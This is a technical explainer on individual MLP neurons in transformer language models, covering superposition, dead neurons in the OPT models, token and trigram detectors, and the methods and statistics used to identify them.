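# Individual neurons in language models: dead, n-gram and positional neurons, and sparse probing

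## What a neuron in a language model is and how researchers study it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network or FFN). For every token, an MLP layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each place in that list is a neuron, and the number in it is the neuron's activation on that token. Researchers who study single neurons want to know whether a given neuron responds to something a person could name, such as a word, a language or a topic, and how its activation affects the model's output.

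Researchers were studying individual neurons in language models slightly before the transformer was introduced. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, reported neurons in BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, that seemed to express single facts such as the capital of Ireland, with about four neurons per fact.

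### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model updates at each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

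What an MLP layer does to the stream at one position fits on a line:

h′ = h + W_out σ(W_in x + b)

Here h is the residual stream before the layer and h′ the stream after it. The vector x is h after normalisation, a rescaling that keeps its size under control. W_in and W_out are weight matrices that the model learns in training, b is a learned vector of biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. (Many models add a second bias after W_out. It is the same for every input and has no bearing on any one neuron.)

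Neuron i has one row of W_in, one entry of b and one column of W_out. Its activation is a single number, σ(row · x + bias), and its contribution to the stream is that number times its column. The layer's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions. Some papers write vectors as rows instead of columns, which transposes the matrices. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) does this, so a neuron's row in its second matrix corresponds to a column of W_out here.

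For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, ignore normalisation, and let σ be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose also that the neuron has input weights (1, −1), bias −0.5 and output weights (−2, 4). If the stream holds (2, 1), the neuron computes 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. ReLU keeps this value, so the neuron adds 0.5 × (−2, 4) = (−1, 2) to the stream, which becomes (1, 3). If the stream holds (1, 2), the neuron computes 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5. ReLU replaces this with zero, so the stream does not change.

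An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The BERT model that Dai and colleagues used, for example, has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLP layers. If the stream has d dimensions, each block has 8d² weights in its two MLP matrices and 4d² in attention, so MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

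### Firing, and why the nonlinearity matters

A ReLU neuron either fires, with an activation above zero, or has an activation of exactly zero and adds nothing to the stream. Meta's OPT models, in which Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that never fire, use ReLU. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that can output small negative values. On the second input above, a GELU neuron would have an activation of about −0.10 and would add (0.2, −0.4) to the stream, a small push in the opposite direction from usual. Researchers therefore need a convention for when a GELU neuron counts as firing. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses the common one, a positive activation. Many newer models have gated neurons, whose activation is the product of a gate term and a linear term.

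The nonlinearity is also why researchers study these activations one by one, rather than the coordinates of the residual stream. The stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes. Rotating the stream turns every coordinate into a mixture of the old ones, but if each matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it is adjusted to match, the model still computes the same function.

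Rotating the inputs to a ReLU, however, changes the result, even if the outputs are rotated back. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately, it treats the coordinate directions differently from other directions. Such coordinates form a privileged basis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for them in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A privileged basis makes it more likely, though not certain, that a meaningful property of the input lines up with one neuron.

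The contrast with the residual stream is also less clear in trained models than in theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values, which should not happen if all directions were alike. They ruled out normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. Models trained with random rotations inserted around the stream performed just as well, so the special coordinates look like a by-product of training rather than something the model needs.

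### MLP layers as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives an influential general account of what neurons do. In this account, each neuron is an entry in a memory. Its input weights are a key, which matches some pattern in the text so far, and its output weights are a value, which makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely. The better the key matches, the higher the neuron's activation and the more of the value the layer adds to its output. In the paper's illustration, a key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value puts most of its weight on "while".

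This is just the layer's formula rewritten as a sum over neurons, which nobody disputes. The empirical claim is that keys match patterns people can recognise and that values predict what comes next. Researchers use four methods to test this claim, which together examine a neuron's input and output.

### Four ways to study a neuron

The most direct way to study a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model and record when the neuron fires. Geva and colleagues did this for a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow,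 typically a shared last word. From layer 10 up, more of them involved topic or meaning.

That supports the "key" half of the account, although the average was 3.6 patterns per neuron. Top examples also show a neuron only at its extremes, and they depend on which text the researcher used. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, where single neurons appeared to have clear meanings partly because of quirks in the dataset and annotators' mistakes. Automation has not removed the problem. Feldhus and Kopf discuss a project in which GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 XL from the text that activated it most. To test each description, a model used it alone to predict the neuron's activations. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more out of a maximum of 1. The low scores may be partly due to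 the describing or predicting model rather than the neurons, and the score can't separate these causes.

Probing starts with a concept rather than a neuron. The researcher labels a set of texts, for example as French or not French, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. If the classifier does well using only one neuron, the concept can be read from that neuron. Radford and colleagues' threshold on the sentiment unit was a test of this kind. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) generalised the idea to k-sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons. Other people can check a probe's score, unlike an impression formed from top examples. But a probe tests only for the concept that was labelled, and a good score shows that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

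Unlike those two methods, vocabulary projection examines the neuron's output, and it needs no text. Researchers multiply the neuron's column of W_out by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the two-dimensional model above has the tokens "sun", with unembedding vector (1, 0), and "umbrella", with (0, 1). The neuron's output weights (−2, 4) then give scores of −2 for "sun" and 4 for "umbrella", so whenever the neuron fires, it lowers the logit of "sun" and raises that of "umbrella". At an activation of 0.5, the changes are −1 and +2. Geva and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring tokens, and Voita and colleagues also look at the lowest-scoring ones, which the neuron suppresses.

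For the last MLP layer, the projection describes the neuron's effect almost literally, since only normalisation and the unembedding come after it. In earlier layers, what the neuron writes is read and transformed by later layers, which the projection does not account for. Geva and colleagues took the single text that activated each neuron most and checked whether the next token in that text was also the neuron's top-ranked token. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the rate for a random guess (0.0004%) but still leaves out the great majority of neurons. The test is strict because it compares only one token from one text. Even so, the "value" half of the account has much less evidence behind it than the "key" half, and this measurement gives it almost no support in the lower layers.

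Researchers test whether a model depends on a neuron by ablating it, which means fixing its activation, usually at zero or at its average value, and measuring how the output changes. Zero suits a ReLU neuron that is silent on most tokens, because its activation is often zero anyway. If a neuron is nearly always active, zero is an unusual value for it, and that alone may cause any damage to the output. Using the average removes the variation but keeps the neuron's typical contribution. Dai and colleagues searched for the "knowledge neurons" of each fact and set them to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons picked only for high activation lowered it by just 1.5%, so the search had found neurons that affect the answer more than other highly active neurons do.

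Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, repeated this kind of edit and found that it shifted the probabilities but seldom changed the model's answer. The same search also traced grammatical number to two BERT neurons, one for "this" and "that" and one for "these" and "those". Because the method finds grammar as readily as geography, its results are weak evidence that the neurons store facts, and Niu and colleagues conclude that they hold patterns of token use. They call the thesis that MLP weights store knowledge as a key-value memory "at best, an oversimplification".

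Ablating one neuron may also do little simply because a layer's output combines the contributions of many neurons. Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The main difficulty in this line of work is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated features, as the 3.6 patterns per neuron suggest. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues' working definition is a property of the input that most people would recognise, but it is often a matter of judgement whether to count one broad feature or several related ones.

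The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A network can give each feature one of these almost perpendicular directions, but the features then interfere with each other, so when one is present, others appear to be slightly present too.

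Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature at full strength registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but the positive ones remain as noise. This noise adds little error as long as two features seldom occur together, and most properties of text are rare enough for that to hold.

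*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explicitly distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. In a layer with two neurons and two features, one feature might raise the activations by (2, 1) and the other by (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, even though there are no more features than neurons. A change of axes would give each feature its own neuron. In superposition, there are more features than neurons, so no change of axes can do this. This led some researchers to use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express the activations as a longer list of features.

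The pentagon result shows that superposition can arise in a trained network, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

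## Dead neurons in the OPT models

Many neurons in the early layers of some language models seem to be unused, even though neurons are scarce according to the superposition account. Voita and colleagues found such neurons in Meta's OPT models. They called a neuron dead if it never fired on a collection of more than 20 million tokens of varied text.

### How the study counted them

Voita and colleagues studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. For most of the study, they used about 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles, maths exercises and Hacker News threads in the Pile, a public text collection, along with Reddit comments and program code. To count dead neurons, they added more Wikipedia, maths and code, as well as European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, abstracts of medical papers and Stack Exchange posts. More varied text makes it less likely that a working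 neuron looks dead just because its subject never came up.

Because OPT uses ReLU, the researchers could tell whether a neuron fired without choosing a threshold, and they recorded only whether each activation was zero. This helped keep the experiment's demand for computing resources low. They ran text through the models without training anything, and loaded one layer at a time onto a single GPU while keeping the other layers in ordinary memory. Their record omits how strongly each neuron fires, but that information isn't needed to identify neurons that never fire.

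In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in roughly the first half of the network, and every neuron in the second half fired at least sometimes. Larger models had more dead neurons than smaller ones, and their living neurons also fired less often. The two kinds of sparsity went together within a model too, since the layers with the most dead neurons were also the layers where the living ones fired most rarely. (Many of those living neurons respond to just a few tokens.)

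*GPTQ* (2022), which presents a method for storing a model's weights in 3 or 4 bits each, independently supports the 66B result. Larger models generally lost less accuracy from this compression, but OPT-66B was an exception, which a footnote links to a "significant fraction of dead units in the early layers". This also suggests that OPT-66B is unusual for its family, so it would be risky to treat the 70% figure, which comes from this model alone, as the normal result of scaling up.

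### Too many neurons for too few concepts?

Voita and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns such as words and short phrases. These are limited in number, so a model with enough neurons can give some of them a neuron each, and a neuron reserved for one word will be inactive most of the time. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the available neurons, so each neuron has to help represent many of them. A larger model has more neurons for roughly the same set of words, which would explain why its early layers are sparser.

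Voita and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis directly. That would require counting the concepts each layer represents, and there is no agreed way to do so. The hypothesis also fits the rarely firing neurons better than the dead ones, because a neuron reserved for a word should fire when the word appears. To explain the dead neurons, one has to assume either that they are left over or that their concepts were missing from the 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues accept that the concepts may have been missing, and argue that this would further support their hypothesis. But if the hypothesis fits both explanations, the number of dead neurons is only weak evidence for or against it.

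Some evidence also suggests that neurons can fire sparsely without representing concepts. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that only a small share of a transformer's neurons are active on any one input, and that the share is smaller in larger models. The same sparsity appeared in models trained on random labels, and even on random inputs, which contain no words or topics that a neuron could specialise in. These experiments measured how many neurons fire at once, not how many never fire, so they don't refute the hypothesis, but they do show that sparsity is weak evidence for neurons with dedicated concepts.

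### What 20 million silent tokens can prove

Suppose that a neuron fires on a fraction p of all tokens, and that the tokens in the sample are independent of each other. The probability that the neuron stays silent on all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability drops to 5% when np is about 3. With n = 20 million, that gives

p ≈ 3 / 20,000,000 = 1.5 in 10 million.

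If a neuron never fires in the sample, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1.5 in 10 million, but not that it is zero. Voita and colleagues put OPT's training data at 180 billion tokens, and a neuron firing at the limiting rate would fire about 27,000 times in one pass through it. *OPT* (2022), the paper that introduced the models, describes a learning-rate schedule over 300 billion tokens, which would raise the figure to 45,000. A neuron that responds to some rare formula or name could therefore have fired thousands of times during training and still look dead in this study.

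Even this bound is too optimistic, because tokens in real text are not independent. We learn much less about other subjects from a thousand tokens of one document on patent law than from a thousand tokens drawn from a thousand documents. Activations are clustered too. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, note that the neurons that fire tend to be highly correlated within a sequence. In the extreme case where a neuron fires only in a few documents on one subject, the sample size that matters is the number of documents. If each document were 2,048 tokens long, the most OPT can process at once, 20 million tokens would make fewer than 10,000 documents. If the neuron never fired in them, we could conclude only that its subject comes up in fewer than about 3 documents in 10,000.

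The sample also differs from OPT's training data. *Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (2024) reconstructs parts of that data, with about 10 billion tokens of US patent documents, 5.5 billion of film and television subtitles, 3 billion from Project Gutenberg's books and 1 billion from another book collection. Voita and colleagues list none of these sources for their sample. A neuron that fires only on the set phrases of patent claims could therefore have fired throughout training and still be counted as dead.

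Measuring activations on more text, including new domains, is one way to test how many of the "dead" neurons are detectors for rare features. If many are, the dead count should keep falling as the sample grows. If the count levels off, most of them probably never activate on any text.

### Why a neuron might never fire

A neuron may show no activity because its trigger is very rare, or because it died in training through a well-known weakness of ReLU. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the model's error. When a ReLU neuron's input is negative, its output is zero and stays zero under small changes, so its input weights and bias have zero gradient. Its output weights also have zero gradient, because their gradient is proportional to the activation. If the input is negative on every token, the neuron gets no gradient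 from the data that could make it fire again.

A dead ReLU neuron in a transformer can start learning again, because its input x comes from the embeddings and earlier layers, which keep learning. The neuron from the earlier example, with input weights (1, −1) and bias −0.5, would be dead if the second coordinate of x were never smaller than the first. Its own weights would then have no gradient. But if changes in the embeddings and earlier layers led to inputs such as (2, 1), the neuron would fire and its weights could be updated again.

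Neurons are usually thought to die by accident. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) describes how adaptive optimisers such as Adam speed up training but can make large jumps that leave a neuron permanently inactive. Many training runs start with a high learning rate, so these deaths would tend to happen early. Some neurons may also be "born dead", with starting weights that happen to give a negative input on all the data. OPT's training met some of these conditions, since it combined ReLU with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

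The remaining explanation is spare capacity, meaning that the layer has more neurons than the model can use and training leaves some idle. This is compatible with gradient death, which describes how a neuron became silent, not whether the model needed it. Interventions could distinguish the explanations. Removing spare neurons should not hurt the model, while removing rare detectors should make it worse on rare text. If the deaths were accidents, preventing them should produce a better model.

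### When neurons die in training

Voita and colleagues looked only at fully trained models. Wild and Anderson (2024) followed neurons through training in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*. Their main model had only six layers, but each MLP layer had 32,768 neurons. They counted a neuron as unused if it didn't fire anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. This is a much looser standard than 20 million tokens, since a batch that small could occasionally miss a neuron that fires on one token in 3,000.

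| Layer | Active in first batch | Switched off during training | Switched on during training | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 10.6% | 8.5% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% | 95.6% |

As in OPT, the dead neurons were concentrated in the early layers, though here the first layer stood out from all the others. Only about 5% of a layer's neurons were dead throughout training, so these make up a small part of the total. In the last layer, more neurons switched on during training than switched off, which confirms that dead neurons can become active.

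Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 training steps, and a great many did so afterwards. The learning rate peaked after 5,000 steps, so if large updates were knocking neurons out, most deaths should have come around then. Wild and Anderson conclude that the deaths are part of how the model organises its features rather than accidents. But the learning rate still affects how many neurons die. When they cut its peak from 0.003 to 0.001, the share of first-layer neurons in use rose from 13.3% to 37.4%, although raising it to 0.005 didn't kill more neurons overall. The deaths therefore can't depend only on what the model needs to represent.

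Here the living neurons fired most often in the first layer, where silent neurons were most common, which is the reverse of the pattern in OPT. Only 13.3% of that layer's neurons fired anywhere in the batch, and 4.1% fired on an average token, so a neuron in use was active on roughly 31% of tokens. In the last two layers, the figure was about 3%. Part of this difference from OPT may come from the looser standard, which counts the rarest detectors as unused and so leaves them out of the average. Still, a layer with many silent neurons need not be a layer of specialised detectors, which is a problem for the concept-to-neuron hypothesis as a general account.

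### Whether the model misses its dead neurons

Deleting a ReLU neuron that never fired on a body of text does not change the model's output on that text. Pruning dead neurons can do harm only if they would fire on other text or if further training would have revived them.

Wild and Anderson tested how masking silent neurons affects further training. After 50,000 of a planned million steps, they ran one batch, noted which neurons were silent (about 30% of the total) and held those at zero for the rest of the run. The model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of an unmasked run. When they masked the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed. Since a single batch is a small sample, the mask must also have included some neurons that fire occasionally, and removing those didn't measurably reduce accuracy either. However, a neuron that helps on one token in ten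 million could be lost without a visible change in average accuracy.

A second experiment suggests that the unused neurons are not simply spare capacity. Wild and Anderson counted the neurons that each layer had in use at the end of a training run, then trained a new model with layers of that size. If the unused neurons had been surplus, the new model should have used nearly all of its neurons and performed about as well as the original. It performed substantially worse, and its layers again left much the same share of neurons unused. The first layer used 22.7% of its neurons in the original model (7,455 of 32,768) and 18.2% in the new one (1,364 of 7,455).

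To explain this result, Wild and Anderson suggest that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its randomly initialised neurons, so a wider layer has more usable starting points. A fixed number of early-layer concepts can't easily explain it, because a layer with fewer neurons should then use all of them. Wild and Anderson did not test their idea further. If they are right, the neurons that end up dead are of no use to the finished model, but the model still benefited from starting with them.

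Work on newer models also suggests that neuron death can make a model worse. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser with which several recent large models were trained instead of AdamW. They found that Muon can create a feedback loop in MLP layers, in which a neuron with small gradients gets small updates, contributes little to the output and so keeps getting small gradients. When they modified Muon so that each neuron's input weights received an update of the same size, no neurons died and a 340-million-parameter model reached a lower loss. The modification also affects living neurons, so the improvement may not have come from the rescued ones. In preliminary results from Cetin and colleagues, measures against dead neurons also improved models trained to be very sparse.

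Dewulf and colleagues also have the best evidence on whether dead neurons are rare detectors. They examined Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, on four datasets, two of web text, one of code and one of maths. About 5,630 of its 524,288 neurons were dead on each dataset, mostly in the first ten layers, and more than 99% of these were dead on all four. If they were specialised detectors, different neurons should have been dead on code and on prose. In the first layer of another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of neurons were dead, again nearly the same ones on every dataset. The researchers call this check preliminary. Both models have gated neurons, which seldom output an exact zero, so "dead" here means that a neuron's activations and gradients fell below chosen thresholds. Meta trained OPT with AdamW, so OPT's neurons can't have died through Muon's feedback loop. The results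 make rare detectors a less likely explanation for most of OPT's dead neurons, but don't rule them out.

A neuron can also become unused while it is still firing. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a 30-million-parameter model with GELU neurons, trained on simple children's stories, in which neurons died "outgoing column first", meaning that their output weights shrank before their input weights did. Most of these neurons were in the first two of the model's six blocks, where about half the neurons ended up nearly unused. A count based only on firing would miss a neuron that responds to the input but writes almost nothing to the residual stream.

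### The 350M exception

One OPT model has no dead neurons. It has 350 million parameters, which makes it the second smallest in the study, so size can't be the reason: the 125M model below it follows the same pattern as the larger ones. Voita and colleagues point to a difference in its architecture. The other OPT models normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it, while the 350M model normalises after the layer has added its output. For an MLP layer, the two arrangements are:

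h′ = h + MLP(norm(h)) in the other models

h′ = norm(h + MLP(h)) in the 350M model

*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) notes the same peculiarity in the published 350M model. In that model, normalisation rescales the residual stream itself after every layer, not just the copy that the next layer reads.

If the placement of the normalisation is responsible, ReLU neurons and OPT's training data are not enough on their own to produce dead neurons. The 350M exception also counts against the simple form of the concept-to-neuron hypothesis. That model has the same kind of text to learn from as the 125M model and more neurons, so under that hypothesis it should also have had neurons to spare. Voita and colleagues conclude more broadly that seemingly minor implementation details can strongly affect how interpretable a model's parts are.

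That lesson rests on a single model, however, and Voita and colleagues don't explain how normalising later would keep neurons alive. A proper test would train two models that differ only in where the normalisation goes and compare their dead neurons throughout training. Whatever the cause, it affects more than the dead neurons, since the 350M model also lacks the sparse response to particular tokens that they found among living neurons in the early layers of all the other OPT models.

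## Neurons that detect single tokens and short phrases

Some of the living neurons in OPT's early layers respond to only a few tokens. For example, a neuron in layer 5 of the 66B model fires when the current token is a form of the word "weather" and hardly ever otherwise. Voita and colleagues, who call these neurons token detectors, looked for them in their main sample of about 5 million tokens.

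### How the study identifies a token detector

Whenever a neuron fires, Voita and colleagues credit the firing to the token at that position, whatever text came before it. They leave out the marker that opens each text, because it alone accounts for most of the firings of many neurons. They then take each neuron through three steps:

1. Count how many different tokens it takes to account for 95% of the neuron's firings, and keep the neuron if the answer is between one and five.
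2. List the tokens that the neuron detects reliably, meaning that it fires at least 95% of the time when the token appears.
3. Accept the neuron as a token detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

Suppose that two invented neurons each fire 1,000 times in the sample:

| Neuron | Token | Times the token appears | Times the neuron fires on it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
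| A | river | 700 | 690 | 98.6% |
| A | River | 200 | 196 | 98.0% |
| A | rivers | 90 | 88 | 97.8% |
| A | all others | – | 26 | – |
| B | bank | 1,500 | 780 | 52.0% |
| B | shore | 200 | 196 | 98.0% |
| B | all others | – | 24 | – |

Neuron A is a token detector. It fires on more than 95% of the appearances of each of three tokens, so all three go on the list. Together they account for 974 of its 1,000 firings, or 97.4%.

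Neuron B also fires almost entirely on a few tokens, with "bank" and "shore" accounting for 97.6% of its firings. But it fires on only about half the appearances of "bank", perhaps those where the text is about rivers rather than money, so only "shore" goes on the list. Since "shore" accounts for just 19.6% of the firings, B is not a token detector. Voita and colleagues excluded neurons like B because they were looking for neurons that respond to a token regardless of context.

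The limit of five applies only to the count in step 1. The list in step 2 can be longer, because a neuron may respond reliably to rare tokens that add little to its total. One detector in the 66B model has eight tokens on its list, all forms of "he", "him" and "himself".

The procedure counts any activation above zero as firing, so a neuron that responds strongly to "river" and very weakly to thousands of other tokens would fail. A token that appears only once in the sample goes on the list after a single firing, so there can be very little evidence that a neuron reliably detects a rare token.

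### How many detectors there are

Larger OPT models have more token detectors, and the 66B model has 5,351. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which produces a different token when a word is capitalized or follows a space. A detector that fires on all the variants gives later layers a single signal for the word.

Although 5,351 sounds like a lot, it is a tiny share of the model. According to *OPT*, the 66B model has 64 layers and a 9,216-dimensional residual stream. At four neurons per dimension in each MLP layer, that makes

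64 × 36,864 = 2,359,296 neurons.

The detectors make up about 0.23% of the model's neurons, and about 0.45% of those in the lower half, where Voita and colleagues looked for them. The share is still small when dead neurons are excluded. If the detectors were spread evenly over the lower 32 layers, each layer would have about 167. In a layer where 70% of the neurons are dead, that would be 1.5% of the roughly 11,000 living ones.

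Voita and colleagues write that "many" of the living neurons in the early layers are "reserved for discrete features". Many neurons do meet the full definition of a token detector, but they are not a large share of the living neurons in those layers. The description fits better if it includes every neuron that passes step 1. In the largest models, a substantial proportion of lower-half neurons get 95% of their firings from one to five tokens, but most of these must fail the later steps. Those that fail may resemble neuron B, which fires only when a particular word appears along with something else in the text.

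Model size also affects where the detectors are. In the smaller models, the number per layer rises and then falls. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the very first layer, and the number then changes in three distinct stages. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models "perform more complicated reasoning with more distinct stages", but the counts only measure where the models detect words, which is weak evidence about how they reason.

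Token-specific neurons also appear in models other than OPT. The blog post *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama 3.2 1B* points to a neuron in a Llama 3 model that activates strongly on the token "Android", though a single example can't show how common such neurons are in newer models.

### Different tokens in different layers

In the 66B model, the detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover more than 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary. Voita and colleagues found that most of the tokens each layer detects are not detected in any layer below it. They call this behaviour ensemble-like, meaning that the layers divide the vocabulary among themselves rather than each working on the results of the one before. They also cite earlier experiments in which researchers dropped or reordered a transformer's layers without much loss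 of performance.

But layers that work in sequence could produce the same pattern, with higher layers detecting new tokens. Suppose a detector in layer 3 weakens the signal of its own token in the residual stream, as many of OPT's detectors seem to do. A neuron in layer 6 would then have less of that signal to respond to, and training might make it a detector for some other token. To test this, researchers could switch off the detectors in one layer and check whether detectors in higher layers still fire on the same tokens as before.

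*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes a broader experiment of this kind, in which researchers skipped one layer and measured how the contributions of later layers changed. Layers in the second half of a network had little influence on later computations, while layers in the first half seem to build on each other's output. OPT's token detectors are in the first half, where the ensemble description fits least well. Both findings could still be right, because the detectors are a small part of each layer and could work independently even if the rest of the layer does not.

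GPT-2 seems to be organised differently from OPT. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found single-token neurons mostly in the first two layers, and many were near-duplicates that fired on the same word. They suggest that these neurons extend the embedding, which may not have room for everything the model needs to represent about a token. However, they selected neurons that recur in separately trained models, which may account for part of the difference.

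OPT may also have multiple neurons that detect the same token. Voita and colleagues' four example detectors each respond to between four and eight tokens. If four were typical, the lists for all 5,351 detectors would have more than 21,000 entries in total, roughly twice the number of different tokens covered.

### Detectors for phrases

An MLP layer processes each position separately, so a neuron can detect a phrase only if attention has already brought information about the earlier tokens to the last one. In their work on sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues describe how a neuron might then respond to "Eiffel Tower": its input weights could be the sum of the directions for "Eiffel" and "Tower". Suppose that each word contributes 1 to the neuron's input and the bias is −1.5. Either word alone leaves the input at −0.5, and the neuron stays silent. Both together bring it to 0.5, and the neuron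 fires. (A model can also spread a phrase over several neurons.)

In an appendix, Voita and colleagues repeat their analysis for bigrams and trigrams. As with single tokens, fewer bigrams or trigrams account for a neuron's firings in larger models. They also search for trigram detectors using the same three steps, but with a limit of 50 trigrams in step 1 instead of five tokens. Larger models have more trigram detectors, and each layer again covers mostly new trigrams. The number of trigrams covered jumps at 30 billion parameters, which Voita and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model can represent more kinds of features.

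The problem with this interpretation is that a neuron can pass the trigram version of the procedure almost by accident. Most distinct trigrams in a sample of 5 million tokens appear only once or a few times. Suppose that a neuron fires 40 times in the sample, each time on a trigram that appears nowhere else. Those 40 trigrams, which is within the limit, account for all its firings, and it fired every time one of them appeared. It therefore counts as a trigram detector even if the 40 phrases have nothing in common. A detector for one rare word would also qualify, because a word that appears 40 times can't end more than 40 different trigrams. The published procedure mentions no minimum number of appearances that would exclude these cases.

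Living neurons fire less often in larger models, so more of them probably qualify as trigram detectors just because they fire rarely. Some of the growth in trigram detectors, and perhaps some of the jump at 30 billion parameters, could therefore reflect rarer firing rather than recognition of more phrases. Counting only trigrams that appear at least, say, 20 times would show how much of the increase remains, but it would need a much larger sample.

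### Writing against the trigger

Voita and colleagues also used vocabulary projection to examine what token detectors write to the residual stream. The "weather" neuron most strongly promotes "patterns" (with a score of 0.11), "conditions" (0.10), "pattern" (0.10), "condition" (0.08) and "proof" (0.07), all of which plausibly follow "weather". Similarly, a detector for "title" promotes "holder", and one for "school" promotes "district". The key-value account predicts this behavior, and these results support it in early layers better than Geva and colleagues' strict test did, though they come from a few chosen examples.

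Three of the four tokens that make the "weather" neuron fire are also among the five it suppresses most, each with a score of about −0.07. For more than 80% of token detectors, the output points away from the tokens that trigger them.

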